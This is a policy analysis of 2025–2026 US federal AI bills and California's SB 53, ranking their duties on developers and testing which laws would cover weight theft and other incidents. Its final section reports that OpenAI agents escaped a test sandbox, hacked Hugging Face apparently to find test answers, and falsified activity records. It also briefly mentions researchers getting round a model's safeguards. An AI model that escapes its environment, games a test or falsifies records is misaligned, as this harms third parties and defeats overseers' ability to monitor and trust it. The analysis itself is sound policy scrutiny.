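Members of both parties have sponsored bills that would place heavy duties on American AI developers, but none of these bills appears to have reached a vote by December 2, 2026. By then, two bills that would place no duties on developers had passed a House committee with no votes against. The table ranks the main bills of 2025 and 2026 by how heavy their duties on American developers would be.

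| Bill | What a developer would have to do | Sponsors | Furthest known stage | Recorded vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China AI Power Report Act | Nothing | Senate version: Husted (R), Warner (D) | House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version | 47–0 |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Nothing, though it could report attacks voluntarily | Huizenga (R), Moolenaar (R) | House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it | Unanimous |
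| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act (H.R. 3919) | Little; the NSA would seek interviews and site visits | LaHood (R), Moolenaar (R), Gottheimer (D), Krishnamoorthi (D) | House Intelligence Committee put it in a larger bill; Congress enacted weaker guidance | None known on this bill alone |
| Great American AI Act | Publish risk plans, hire licensed auditors, report serious incidents | Obernolte (R), Franklin (R), Houchin (R), Trahan (D), Subramanyam (D), Peters (D) | Discussion draft | None |
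| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Similar duties, and obey emergency orders to suspend a model | The same six | Introduced; Trahan is rewriting it | None known |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Be able to shut a model down, and do so when ordered | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Introduced | None known |
| Senate draft | Design products to prevent catastrophes; accept a government block on unsafe releases | Negotiators: Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Talks, with no published text by mid-September | None |

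The first three bills treat the developer as a victim, while the other four treat it as a possible source of harm.

### Bills aimed at foreign companies

The China AI Power Report Act would only require the government to write reports. According to Siasat, an Indian news outlet, the secretaries of commerce and state would assess China's advanced AI every year for three years. The assessments would cover China's chips, data centres, models and research programmes, and its attempts to acquire intellectual property illicitly. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version on January 21, 2026. Jon Husted, who introduced the Senate version with Mark Warner, said China's strategy "has never been to compete, but to steal and exploit". Warner also spoke of stopping foreign adversaries from exploiting American innovation.

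Bill Huizenga's H.R. 8283 goes further. The government would publicly name the foreign companies it held responsible for distillation attacks and could punish them. According to Just Security, the 180-day assessment would also have to identify who supplied the fraudulent accounts. It would cover the attackers' methods, the countries they worked from and any help from governments. A report to Congress would follow 30 days later, with annual updates for three years.

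Commerce Department officials and an interagency committee would then decide by majority vote whether to add an attacker to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. They could also add the attacker's majority-owned affiliates. Just Security considers the President's discretion over sanctions under the bill useful because a president can withhold them in return for a verifiable promise to stop, which automatic sanctions would not allow.

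The White House took a similar approach in Michael Kratsios's memorandum of April 23, 2026, the day after the committee approved H.R. 8283. Kratsios committed the administration to telling American AI companies about large foreign distillation campaigns, including who was behind them and how they worked. The administration would also develop defensive practices with industry and help companies coordinate with one another. Kratsios promised only to "explore a range of measures" for punishment. The memorandum places no duties on American developers.

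Suppose one developer notices that 3,000 accounts with the same payment details are collecting programming answers around the clock. Its competitors could look for the same pattern if they knew about it, but their lawyers may worry that sharing this information would break antitrust law. Just Security reports that this uncertainty has limited sharing through the Frontier Model Forum. It recommends official guidance first and a statutory exemption later, which would give developers legal protection without adding a duty.

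The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $35 million through 2031, for the equivalent of five full-time employees and their operating expenses. American businesses would also have to monitor some foreign transactions, block sanctioned companies' assets and give up deals that are now legal. The office expects these requirements to affect few people and cost well below $214 million a year, the level at which federal law treats a mandate on the private sector as large. Foreign companies would therefore bear most of the burden.

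### What changed between the June draft and the July bill

The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act are easy to confuse because they share sponsors and many ideas. Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and four colleagues released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft on June 4, 2026. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, is a stand-alone bill drawn from that draft, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

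| Feature | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Three tiers, based on computing used in training, revenue and AI spending |
| Weight security | Includes a review by Congress's audit office | Developers must describe and follow their own protections, subject to federal minimums |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
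| Power to suspend a dangerous model | None | Commerce Department, by emergency order |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
| Money for the regulator | $100 million a year for three years for the Commerce Department's AI centre | No general funding; developers pay for registration |
| State laws | Blocks laws on model development for three years | Blocks new duties in three areas, with no time limit |

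Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, gives the draft's revenue threshold and describes the licensed auditors who would check developers' risk plans. The draft also contains the three-year limit on preemption that Kelley (2026) reported in June in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. People still attribute this limit to the later bill, the FRONTIER Act, which has no such limit as filed. At a panel in December, the Utah state legislator Doug Fiefia criticized a three-year provision in what *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) calls the proposed Frontier AI Act.

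### How the FRONTIER Act would protect weights

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also write, publish and follow a safety plan, and pay an independent auditor every year to check that it has done so. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also hire a licensed organization to judge whether the plan is good enough and report at least every six months.

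The plan must cover nine subjects, including how the developer protects "nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The word "nonpublic" leaves developers free to publish their own weights.

The bill mandates security but doesn't say how strong the protection must be. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the plans. The official could require established industry practice or defences against leading state hackers. Until those requirements are set, a developer whose plan promised little would have few obligations.

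The bill lists four kinds of incident that a developer must report:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or someone altering or copying them without permission
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk (deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count).

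If a very large developer finds good evidence on a Monday morning that an intruder has copied its newest weights, it must tell the Under Secretary by Thursday morning, even if the thief has not yet used the model and has not been identified. The Under Secretary can then order a special assessment. If the assessors find that the company ignored its published security plan, the Attorney General can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of the violation.

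Fines of that size might change a company's decision about security. In the example from the case for leaving developers alone, a company refused to pay $300 million for an upgrade that was worth only $100 million to it. If it had promised the upgrade in its plan and ignored the promise for a year, it could owe $365 million. A company that expected the full fine would do better to buy the upgrade, and better still to leave it out of the plan unless the federal minimum required it.

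The bill also allows the Secretary of Commerce to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk as a serious chance that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping control. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it based on new findings. A company that disobeyed an order could have to pay $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

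### Shutdown orders and the Senate talks

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the same week as the FRONTIER Act. According to Roll Call, a company could pay up to $2 million a day if it lacked the required ability to shut a model down, and up to $20 million a day if it refused a shutdown order. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

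Congress would need to reconcile parts of the two bills if it wanted both. The FRONTIER Act would make its own emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorize such a restriction only if it expressly referred to that procedure.

Developers may like that clause because of what happened to Anthropic in June 2026. The Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic said publicly that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily suspended both models for everyone, including its American customers, Roll Call reported. The department lifted the controls later that month. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials acting on grounds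 of imminent catastrophic risk would have to offer the developer a hearing, and the developer could seek court review of a final order. Officials might still use export controls on other grounds.

The Senate draft could place the broadest duty on developers. Stan, citing Reuters, reported in September that it would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. If the government blocked a release, the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The senators still disagreed about who should run the tests. Ted Cruz spoke of biological and nuclear dangers, while Amy Klobuchar wanted developers to test their models with government experts.

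### What the committee votes can show

Both unanimous votes came from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, whereas bills that impose general duties on AI companies usually go to the commerce committees. The votes are therefore weak evidence of support for audits or shutdown orders. Committee chairs also tend to schedule votes they expect to win.

Huizenga introduced H.R. 8283 on April 15, according to the U.S. House of Representatives, and the committee approved it a week later. By early December the FRONTIER Act had been pending for more than four months, and its sponsors were still changing it. The FRONTIER Act is longer and needed more work, and an election campaign took up part of that time. Even so, members evidently found it easier to agree on punishing foreign companies than on imposing duties on American developers.

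Both original sponsors of H.R. 8283 are Republicans, whereas three Republicans and three Democrats backed the Great American AI Act. Those six members' support doesn't show what the other 429 House members think. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Democrats in Congress criticized the draft's preemption and that Republicans said its regulation could undermine innovation.

Chip exports offer another test, since controls on them cost American companies money. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported that lawmakers were discussing language from four chip bills for the annual defence act. One would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions. Concern about China can therefore unite the parties even when an American industry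 loses sales. But restricting whom a company may sell to is a different burden from a yearly audit of how it works, and support for the first need not extend to the second.

### Did talk of Chinese theft prepare the ground?

None of the original sponsors of H.R. 3919 or H.R. 8283 is among the six lawmakers behind the FRONTIER Act or the two behind the AI Kill Switch Act, though some may have added their names to other bills later. This weakens one possible explanation for who sponsored these two heavier bills, which is that the campaign against Chinese theft made Republicans comfortable with regulating AI developers. If it had, some of the same lawmakers should appear on both kinds of bill.

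The wording of the FRONTIER Act doesn't suggest such a link either. The bill never mentions China or a foreign adversary. It treats the copying of weights as a safety incident, alongside loss of control, no matter who copies them.

The sponsors' statements are more mixed. In remarks published by FedScoop, Trahan said AI threatened "our national security, our safety, and our workforce". Erin Houchin, one of the Republican sponsors, said America should lead the world in AI and "not regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty different sets of state laws. She used competition with China to argue for preempting state laws, not for guarding weights.

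The earlier campaign may still have helped with the part of the safety plan that protects weights. By 2026 members of both parties had already backed such protection in H.R. 3919 and, for Pentagon contractors, in Section 1513, so Trahan and Obernolte had good reason to expect little opposition to it. This would explain one of the plan's nine subjects, but not the duties to assess a model's dangers or bring in outside auditors.

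### Did the July incidents change minds?

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents influenced the AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu and Moran introduced a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Lieu said powerful AI systems could "go rogue, behave in extremely dangerous ways, or even resist human intervention". Moran was more optimistic, saying that AI would keep advancing "and it should", but he wanted people to remain able to control it. Neither man mentions Chinese theft in the statements Roll Call quotes.

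The attack did not bring the FRONTIER Act's sponsors together, because they had released their June draft more than a month before it happened. It could have prompted some of their additions, such as the power to suspend models and the shorter reporting deadline, which both appeared in the text dated July 22. But the section on emergency orders is about 16 pages long, so congressional staff had probably begun writing it before the public learned of the attack.

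Suhas Subramanyam responded to the incident more directly. Kelley (2026) reported in August that he wanted the bill to include rules on containing AI systems and hoped for a committee session in September (*Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). He had already sponsored the June draft, so the attack seems to have changed what he wanted in the bill more than whether he would support it.

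### Preemption as a bargain

A third explanation is that Republicans accepted federal duties in return for limits on state laws. Many Democrats wanted binding rules for developers, while many Republicans and technology companies wanted one national standard. After the Senate almost unanimously removed the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, preemption would clearly have to be paired with something else.

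Executive action has not been a secure substitute for preemption by Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes an order by President Trump, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement, none of which is a statute. EPIC argues that the administration has no power to override state laws. If courts agreed, lasting preemption would have to come from Congress.

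The FRONTIER Act would preempt less state law than the draft. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. They could still regulate companies that use AI, protect minors, apply general laws and set rules for their own purchases. The act seems to allow a simple state duty to guard weights, such as the one that takes effect in Illinois in January 2027, but it would block a state rule requiring developers to report stolen weights to the state.

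The July bill narrowed the subjects covered, but it gave supporters of preemption more on duration, since its limits on states would never expire. The sponsors' continued support for the bill is therefore weak evidence that they cared little about preemption.

Trahan's later changes provide a better test. On November 19 she released an outline based on "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. Lau and colleagues, relying on Politico, wrote that Obernolte had not yet signed on to her changes and that she might go ahead without him. This is what one would expect if his support had depended partly on preemption.

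Obernolte may also object to other duties in the new version, which would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Or he may simply want to wait. The elections of November 3, which gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January, reduced Trahan's need for Republican votes in the House. Her move shows what she prefers when she has more power, and suggests that the earlier preemption clause was at least partly a concession.

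Some Republicans support duties on developers without insisting on preemption of state laws. Roll Call's account of the AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran co-sponsored, does not mention overriding state laws. Fiefia, a Republican, has proposed a Utah law that would make AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He withdrew it earlier in 2026 but plans to reintroduce it. He thinks Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he opposes broad preemption because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

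Preemption best explains the coalition behind the June draft, since the bargain was in the text from the start and a sponsor has hesitated now that the bargain is changing. The July attack better explains the AI Kill Switch Act. The third explanation, that talk of foreign theft led Republicans to accept broader duties, has the weakest evidence.

### What voters and companies want

Polling provides little evidence on this point. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined the two subjects, a voter angry about a data centre's electricity use would give the same answer as one worried about stolen weights. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres that day,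 so local concerns probably account for part of the 56 per cent.

The exit poll figure doesn't separate Republicans from Democrats or show whether either group would support weight security or safety testing. A useful poll would describe both kinds of duty in similar words, and would ask some people about protecting models from "Chinese spies" and others about protecting them from "theft". If Republican support were much lower under the second wording, much of that support would depend on the mention of China. The exit poll came months after the sponsors had written their bills, so it could not have influenced them, though it may influence the next Congress.

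Trade associations have focused on preemption and legal protection. The Information Technology Industry Council and the software association BSA praised the June draft for renewing a law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without fear of lawsuits or antitrust cases, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The draft would have renewed that law through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The FRONTIER Act omits the renewal, so it offers those two groups less.

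The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, wants the same rules in every state. It estimated in November 2025 that preempting state laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate would be much smaller if state laws were assumed to slow adoption only slightly. The association's head, Matt Schruers, said at the December panel that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that companies needed a harmonized national approach. His association was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act.

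Some business leaders want more regulation than that. Lau and colleagues describe a roadmap from the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, that calls for mandatory incident reports, liability rules and a government power to stop the release of catastrophically risky models. One safety group also said the sponsors' June draft did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

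### Where the bills stood in December 2026

H.R. 8283 could still become law through the annual defence act. In the spring, Just Security listed it among the Foreign Affairs Committee's export control bills that negotiators might add to the act. Lau and colleagues named four bills in their December account of the talks, all concerning chips or related technology. H.R. 8283 was not among them, but their list may not be complete.

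Any bill Congress has not enacted lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Senate talks will also change, because John Thune and Ted Cruz will lose their positions as majority leader and committee chair. Democrats will control the agenda in both chambers, but they will need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

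Some Republicans are still working with Democrats on the subject. In November, Moran became a co-chair of the new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer. The caucus already has more than two dozen members and plans to help write AI bills. Trahan had not published the full text of her new version by the end of November. A committee vote on her bill would show whether Republicans will accept audits and a weight-security duty when states can keep their own stricter laws.

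## Which risks would a law against foreign theft cover?

Critics of the foreign-adversary framing expect a law written against Chinese spies to miss other dangers. The test below applies four legal texts to eight possible incidents. Section 6601, on NSA guidance, and Section 1513, on Pentagon contractors, are federal law. SB 53 is a California law in force since January 2026, and the fourth text is the FRONTIER Act as its sponsors filed it in July. Only Section 6601 is limited to foreign attackers, so the other three show what legislators write without that limit.

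### Weight security in state law

SB 53 grew out of concern about catastrophes, not espionage. It applies most fully to "large" frontier developers, which have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These developers must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover ten subjects, including cybersecurity to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

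The phrase about internal and external parties covers almost any human thief, whatever their nationality or motive. An employee or contractor is an internal party, and a spy, a gang or a competitor is an external one. The word "unreleased" is less clear, because companies sell access to many of their best models without releasing the weights. It presumably describes the weights and not the model, since otherwise the law would stop protecting a model's weights once the company sold access to it. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by using "nonpublic" instead. It also omits the phrase about parties, which could matter if a model copied its own weights, because a court might hesitate to call software a party.

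California's SB 53 doesn't specify how strong the protection for model weights must be. A company that promised ordinary office security and delivered it would probably comply. If it broke that promise, it could face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Because SB 53 has a revenue threshold, a start-up that had spent $2 billion on AI over three years and earned $100 million wouldn't need a plan for protecting its weights, however good its model was. The FRONTIER Act would require one.

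Ziosi (2026) points out in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, by Assemblymember Alex Bores, as building on the California law. The RAISE Act would therefore probably give much the same results in the cases below, though a small difference in one definition could change several of them.

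Illinois' SB 315 requires companies to guard weights against theft and tampering, which closely matches California's phrase "modification or transfer". The Illinois act's main addition is a requirement for outside auditors, which KTVU calls the first in the country. California officials have a company's published plan and its own account of how it follows that plan. An auditor could check whether the promised protections exist.

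All three are AI safety laws. Legislators in California and Illinois imposed general duties to protect weights as part of safety regulation. Congress talked far more about theft but has not imposed such a duty.

### Eight cases

The first four cases involve someone copying the weights of a closed frontier model. In the fifth, a foreign intelligence service learns how a company trains its models but gets no weights. Nobody steals the developer's property in the last three. The entries mean the following:

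- **Names it:** the wording includes the case, either specifically or under a general term such as theft.
- **Catastrophes only:** the wording includes the case, but only where it threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property.
- **Helps:** the wording leaves the case out, but the protections would make it harder.
- **No:** the text does nothing about the case.

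| Case | Section 6601 | Section 1513 | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Who must guard against it today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign intelligence service breaks in and copies the weights | Names it | Names it | Names it | Names it | Large developers, under SB 53 |
| An employee copies the weights for a private foreign company | Helps | Names it | Names it | Names it | Large developers, under SB 53 |
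| A criminal group steals the weights and demands a ransom | Helps | Names it | Names it | Names it | Large developers, under SB 53 |
| An American competitor steals the weights | Helps | Names it | Names it | Names it | Large developers, under SB 53 |
| A foreign intelligence service learns training methods, without any weights | Names it | Names it | Helps | Helps | Nobody |
| A model acts outside its test environment | Helps | Helps | Catastrophes only | Names it | Large developers, under SB 53, for catastrophes |
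| A customer misuses a released model | No | No | Catastrophes only | Catastrophes only | Large developers, under SB 53, for catastrophes |
| A company's leaders misuse their own model | No | No | Catastrophes only | Catastrophes only | Large developers, under SB 53, for catastrophes |

Of the 32 combinations of text and case, the text names the case in 16, covers only catastrophes in five, helps in seven and does nothing in four. Section 6601 names two cases, SB 53 four, and Section 1513 and the FRONTIER Act five each. These totals depend on which cases are chosen. Adding three more kinds of thief would raise the scores of the two federal security provisions, while adding three more kinds of misuse would lower them.

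The last column probably matters more than the totals. Section 6601 places no duty on developers, the Pentagon had not proposed its contract rules by July 2026, and Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. All of a large developer's current duties in these eight cases therefore come from California law.

### What the foreign limit leaves out

Section 6601 and Section 1513 are useful to compare because both concern security and Congress passed them in the same act. Section 6601 addresses "nation-state adversaries", while Section 1513 addresses "cyber threat actors". Their coverage differs in three rows: the employee working for a foreign company, the criminal group and the American competitor. The foreign limit therefore excludes these three cases from Section 6601, although its guidance would still help in each.

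A law against foreign theft would help because a developer rarely knows who is behind a theft while it is happening. A security team that sees two terabytes leaving the network has to stop the transfer before it can find out who the buyer is. Even afterwards, it can be hard to distinguish a foreign company from a foreign state, as Linwei Ding's overturned espionage convictions showed. NSA guidance that ignored employees unless they worked directly for a government would be useless against most spies, so any sensible version would cover all insiders.

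A law limited to foreign theft could do some harm when a criminal gang steals weights and demands a ransom. A state that steals weights will usually keep quiet about it, but a gang may threaten to publish them, which would make the model available to other criminals and foreign governments. The developer would have to decide whether to pay and whom to warn, and guidance about nation-states might not cover either question. Congress could have avoided this problem while keeping its focus on foreign threats, since H.R. 3919 also covered "other highly resourced actors".

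SB 53's security clause mentions the ransom case, but its reporting rules do little about it. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but unauthorized copying of weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a gang copies a model's weights in March and demands a ransom, the developer doesn't have to tell the state unless someone is hurt. If someone uses the stolen model to cause a death in September, the 15 days begin only when the developer discovers the connection, which may never happen.

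The FRONTIER Act's definition is almost the same but does not require an injury, according to the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, so the Act's 72-hour deadline would apply. Officials could then warn other developers, who might be the gang's next targets. California's rule is narrower for reasons unrelated to foreign framing. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

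### Methods that leave without the weights

In the fifth row, the two security provisions cover the risk of a foreign service learning training methods, while the two texts without a foreign emphasis protect only weights, which is the reverse of the expected pattern. Section 6601 directs the NSA to identify parts of AI development that would "contribute to progress made by nation-state adversaries", according to AGORA, and training methods fit that description well. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act address what a dangerous model might do, and a training method poses that risk only once somebody uses it to build a model.

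The national security framing can broaden a law, because a legislator who worries about America's lead in AI has a reason to protect anything that would help a rival catch up, including methods that pose no direct danger to the public.

RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights lists 44 ways an attacker could obtain them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who rated recruiting or deceiving people as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level, from amateurs to the best-resourced states. These ratings are plausible for knowledge that researchers carry in their heads, though they are judgments rather than counts of actual thefts. The report also finds no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect.

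Suppose a researcher has dinner with a new acquaintance who works for a foreign intelligence service, and describes a training technique that halves the computing needed for a given result. A laboratory with 50,000 chips could then do the work of one with 100,000, which would undo part of the effect of American export controls on chips. The researcher's employer would not have breached any duty under SB 53, because no model weights were transferred.

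Weight security does help a little, because anyone with the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. This is why SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act are marked "Helps" in the table. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat protecting the weights as a starting point, to which a company would add other measures, mainly dividing up research so that few people know all of it. At the two highest security levels, a company might also have to vet its staff to government standards and restrict researchers' travel and communications.

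California had good reason to leave methods out. Scientists publish their ideas and change employers, and a legal duty to keep methods secret would interfere with both. It could also revive the suspicion of Chinese-born researchers that the China Initiative caused. RAND's report takes no position on which methods companies should keep secret.

The omission is a bigger problem for people who support weight security to stay ahead of China. If a law protected only weights, a foreign intelligence service could concentrate on getting methods from the people who know them. Section 1513 is somewhat better because it covers methods, but according to AGORA, it covers only those used to develop a system the Pentagon has acquired. It may not cover a method that a company is saving for its next model, and it is hard to see how a contract rule would govern what employees say in private conversations.

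### Misuse without theft

The four "No" entries concern customers and company leaders, who can misuse a model without stealing it. Removing "nation-state" from Section 6601 would not change these entries, as Section 1513 shows. Any law that deals only with security would have the same two gaps, whoever its sponsors were worried about.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act cover only the risks that could kill many people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Using a model to steal $5 million from pensioners would fall far below those thresholds.

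Under California's SB 53, the harm must be large enough and must also come from one of three kinds of conduct by the model: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Suppose a hacker directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid that causes $2 billion in damage. Because the hacker oversees the model, the model follows instructions, and no weapon on California's list is involved, the attack seems to fall outside SB 53's definition. The FRONTIER Act adds cyber weapons to the list and would probably cover the attack if the model's help was not publicly available.

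The same condition weakens SB 53 against a company's leaders. The company's plan must address catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models, and every three months it must normally send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks. But if the chief executive ordered and supervised a cyberattack, a human would again be in charge. Leaders also write the plan they must follow. SB 53 does give employees a way to report dangers to the state, and the FRONTIER Act would require licensed outsiders to assess internal use at the very largest developers. Either might expose an executive's misuse. A plan to seize political power without violence would still fall below both thresholds.

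### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident is the hardest of the eight cases because there was a break-in, but the intruder was an American company's own software. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. Agents built on those models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, apparently to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own work, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

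OpenAI investigated the attack and gave access to two outside groups: METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The groups reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack. According to Mission Local, OpenAI restricted them to activity from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. It also reports that the groups agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. The public therefore knows much more about what the agents did than about whether OpenAI was careless.

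No duty based on theft seems to have applied. The agents sought another company's confidential data, but laws on weight security protect a developer's own weights, and the published accounts include no report that OpenAI's were copied. Neither federal provision placed a binding duty on OpenAI at the time.

KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, to imagine that a foreign state had carried out the same intrusion on purpose. He said people would probably call it "a dangerous act of cyber-espionage" and that it would lead to an indictment or sanctions. The damage to Hugging Face would have been the same, but espionage and computer crime laws depend heavily on intent, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the intrusion.

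Good security might still have prevented it, which explains the two "Helps" entries for this case. Barriers between a company's internal machines slow down a program as well as a person, and a team that watches outgoing connections may notice either. But these are the most doubtful entries in the table. Advice for stopping attackers who start outside the company may barely cover software the company runs deliberately, so an NSA guide to stopping spies might not have recommended that OpenAI monitor its own agents. After the attack, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored them in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

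SB 53 came closer to requiring a report, but it did not require one. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Office of Emergency Services, said the incident "did not meet the threshold". Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident clearly didn't fit. Two of them, copied weights and loss of control, require injuries, and none were reported. The third requires catastrophic harm, and nothing suggested harm on the scale the law describes.

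The fourth kind of incident, which is more arguable, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. METR found that agents had falsified parts of their activity records. KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion applies only to this fourth kind of incident, and only when the developer designed the evaluation to elicit the deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. The state could still have concluded that the agents' behaviour didn't show enough added risk of a catastrophe, and Snow's judgment is the only official one so far.

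A different part of SB 53 probably did apply. OpenAI's plan had to cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has met this safety duty, because the summaries developers send the state are exempt from its public records law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

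Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the attack, because the bill covers any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not anyone is injured. The 72 hours to report would have started when OpenAI had good reason to believe it had lost control, so investigators would have needed to establish what it knew in May. The bill's definitions don't explain what counts as loss of control. According to NPR, California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Read broadly, the bill could have required a report each time, while SB 53 seems to have produced no reports.

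California's review process won't necessarily fix this. SB 53 requires the state's technology department to suggest yearly updates to the law's definitions of frontier models and developers, but not to its definition of an incident. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, though nobody can know whether either would have stopped the agents.

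OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed but asked for a wider law in August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. It proposed that developers monitor models during training and testing for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would cover a repeat of the July attack, but the proposed wording calls for monitoring, and a company can monitor its agents without telling the government what it finds.

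In the meantime, California is using older law. On November 16 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco for creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that the company misled the public about its safety, according to Lecher (2026), *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Pennsylvania Attorney General Dave Sunday, a Republican, has joined other states' attorneys general in demanding information from the company, according to his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

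Neither of Bonta's claims depends on a foreign adversary or a theft of weights. He is asking the court to make OpenAI monitor its agents and secure its testing environments. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If the court counted each of the 80 alleged losses of control as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, so a court order on how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more to the company than the fine.

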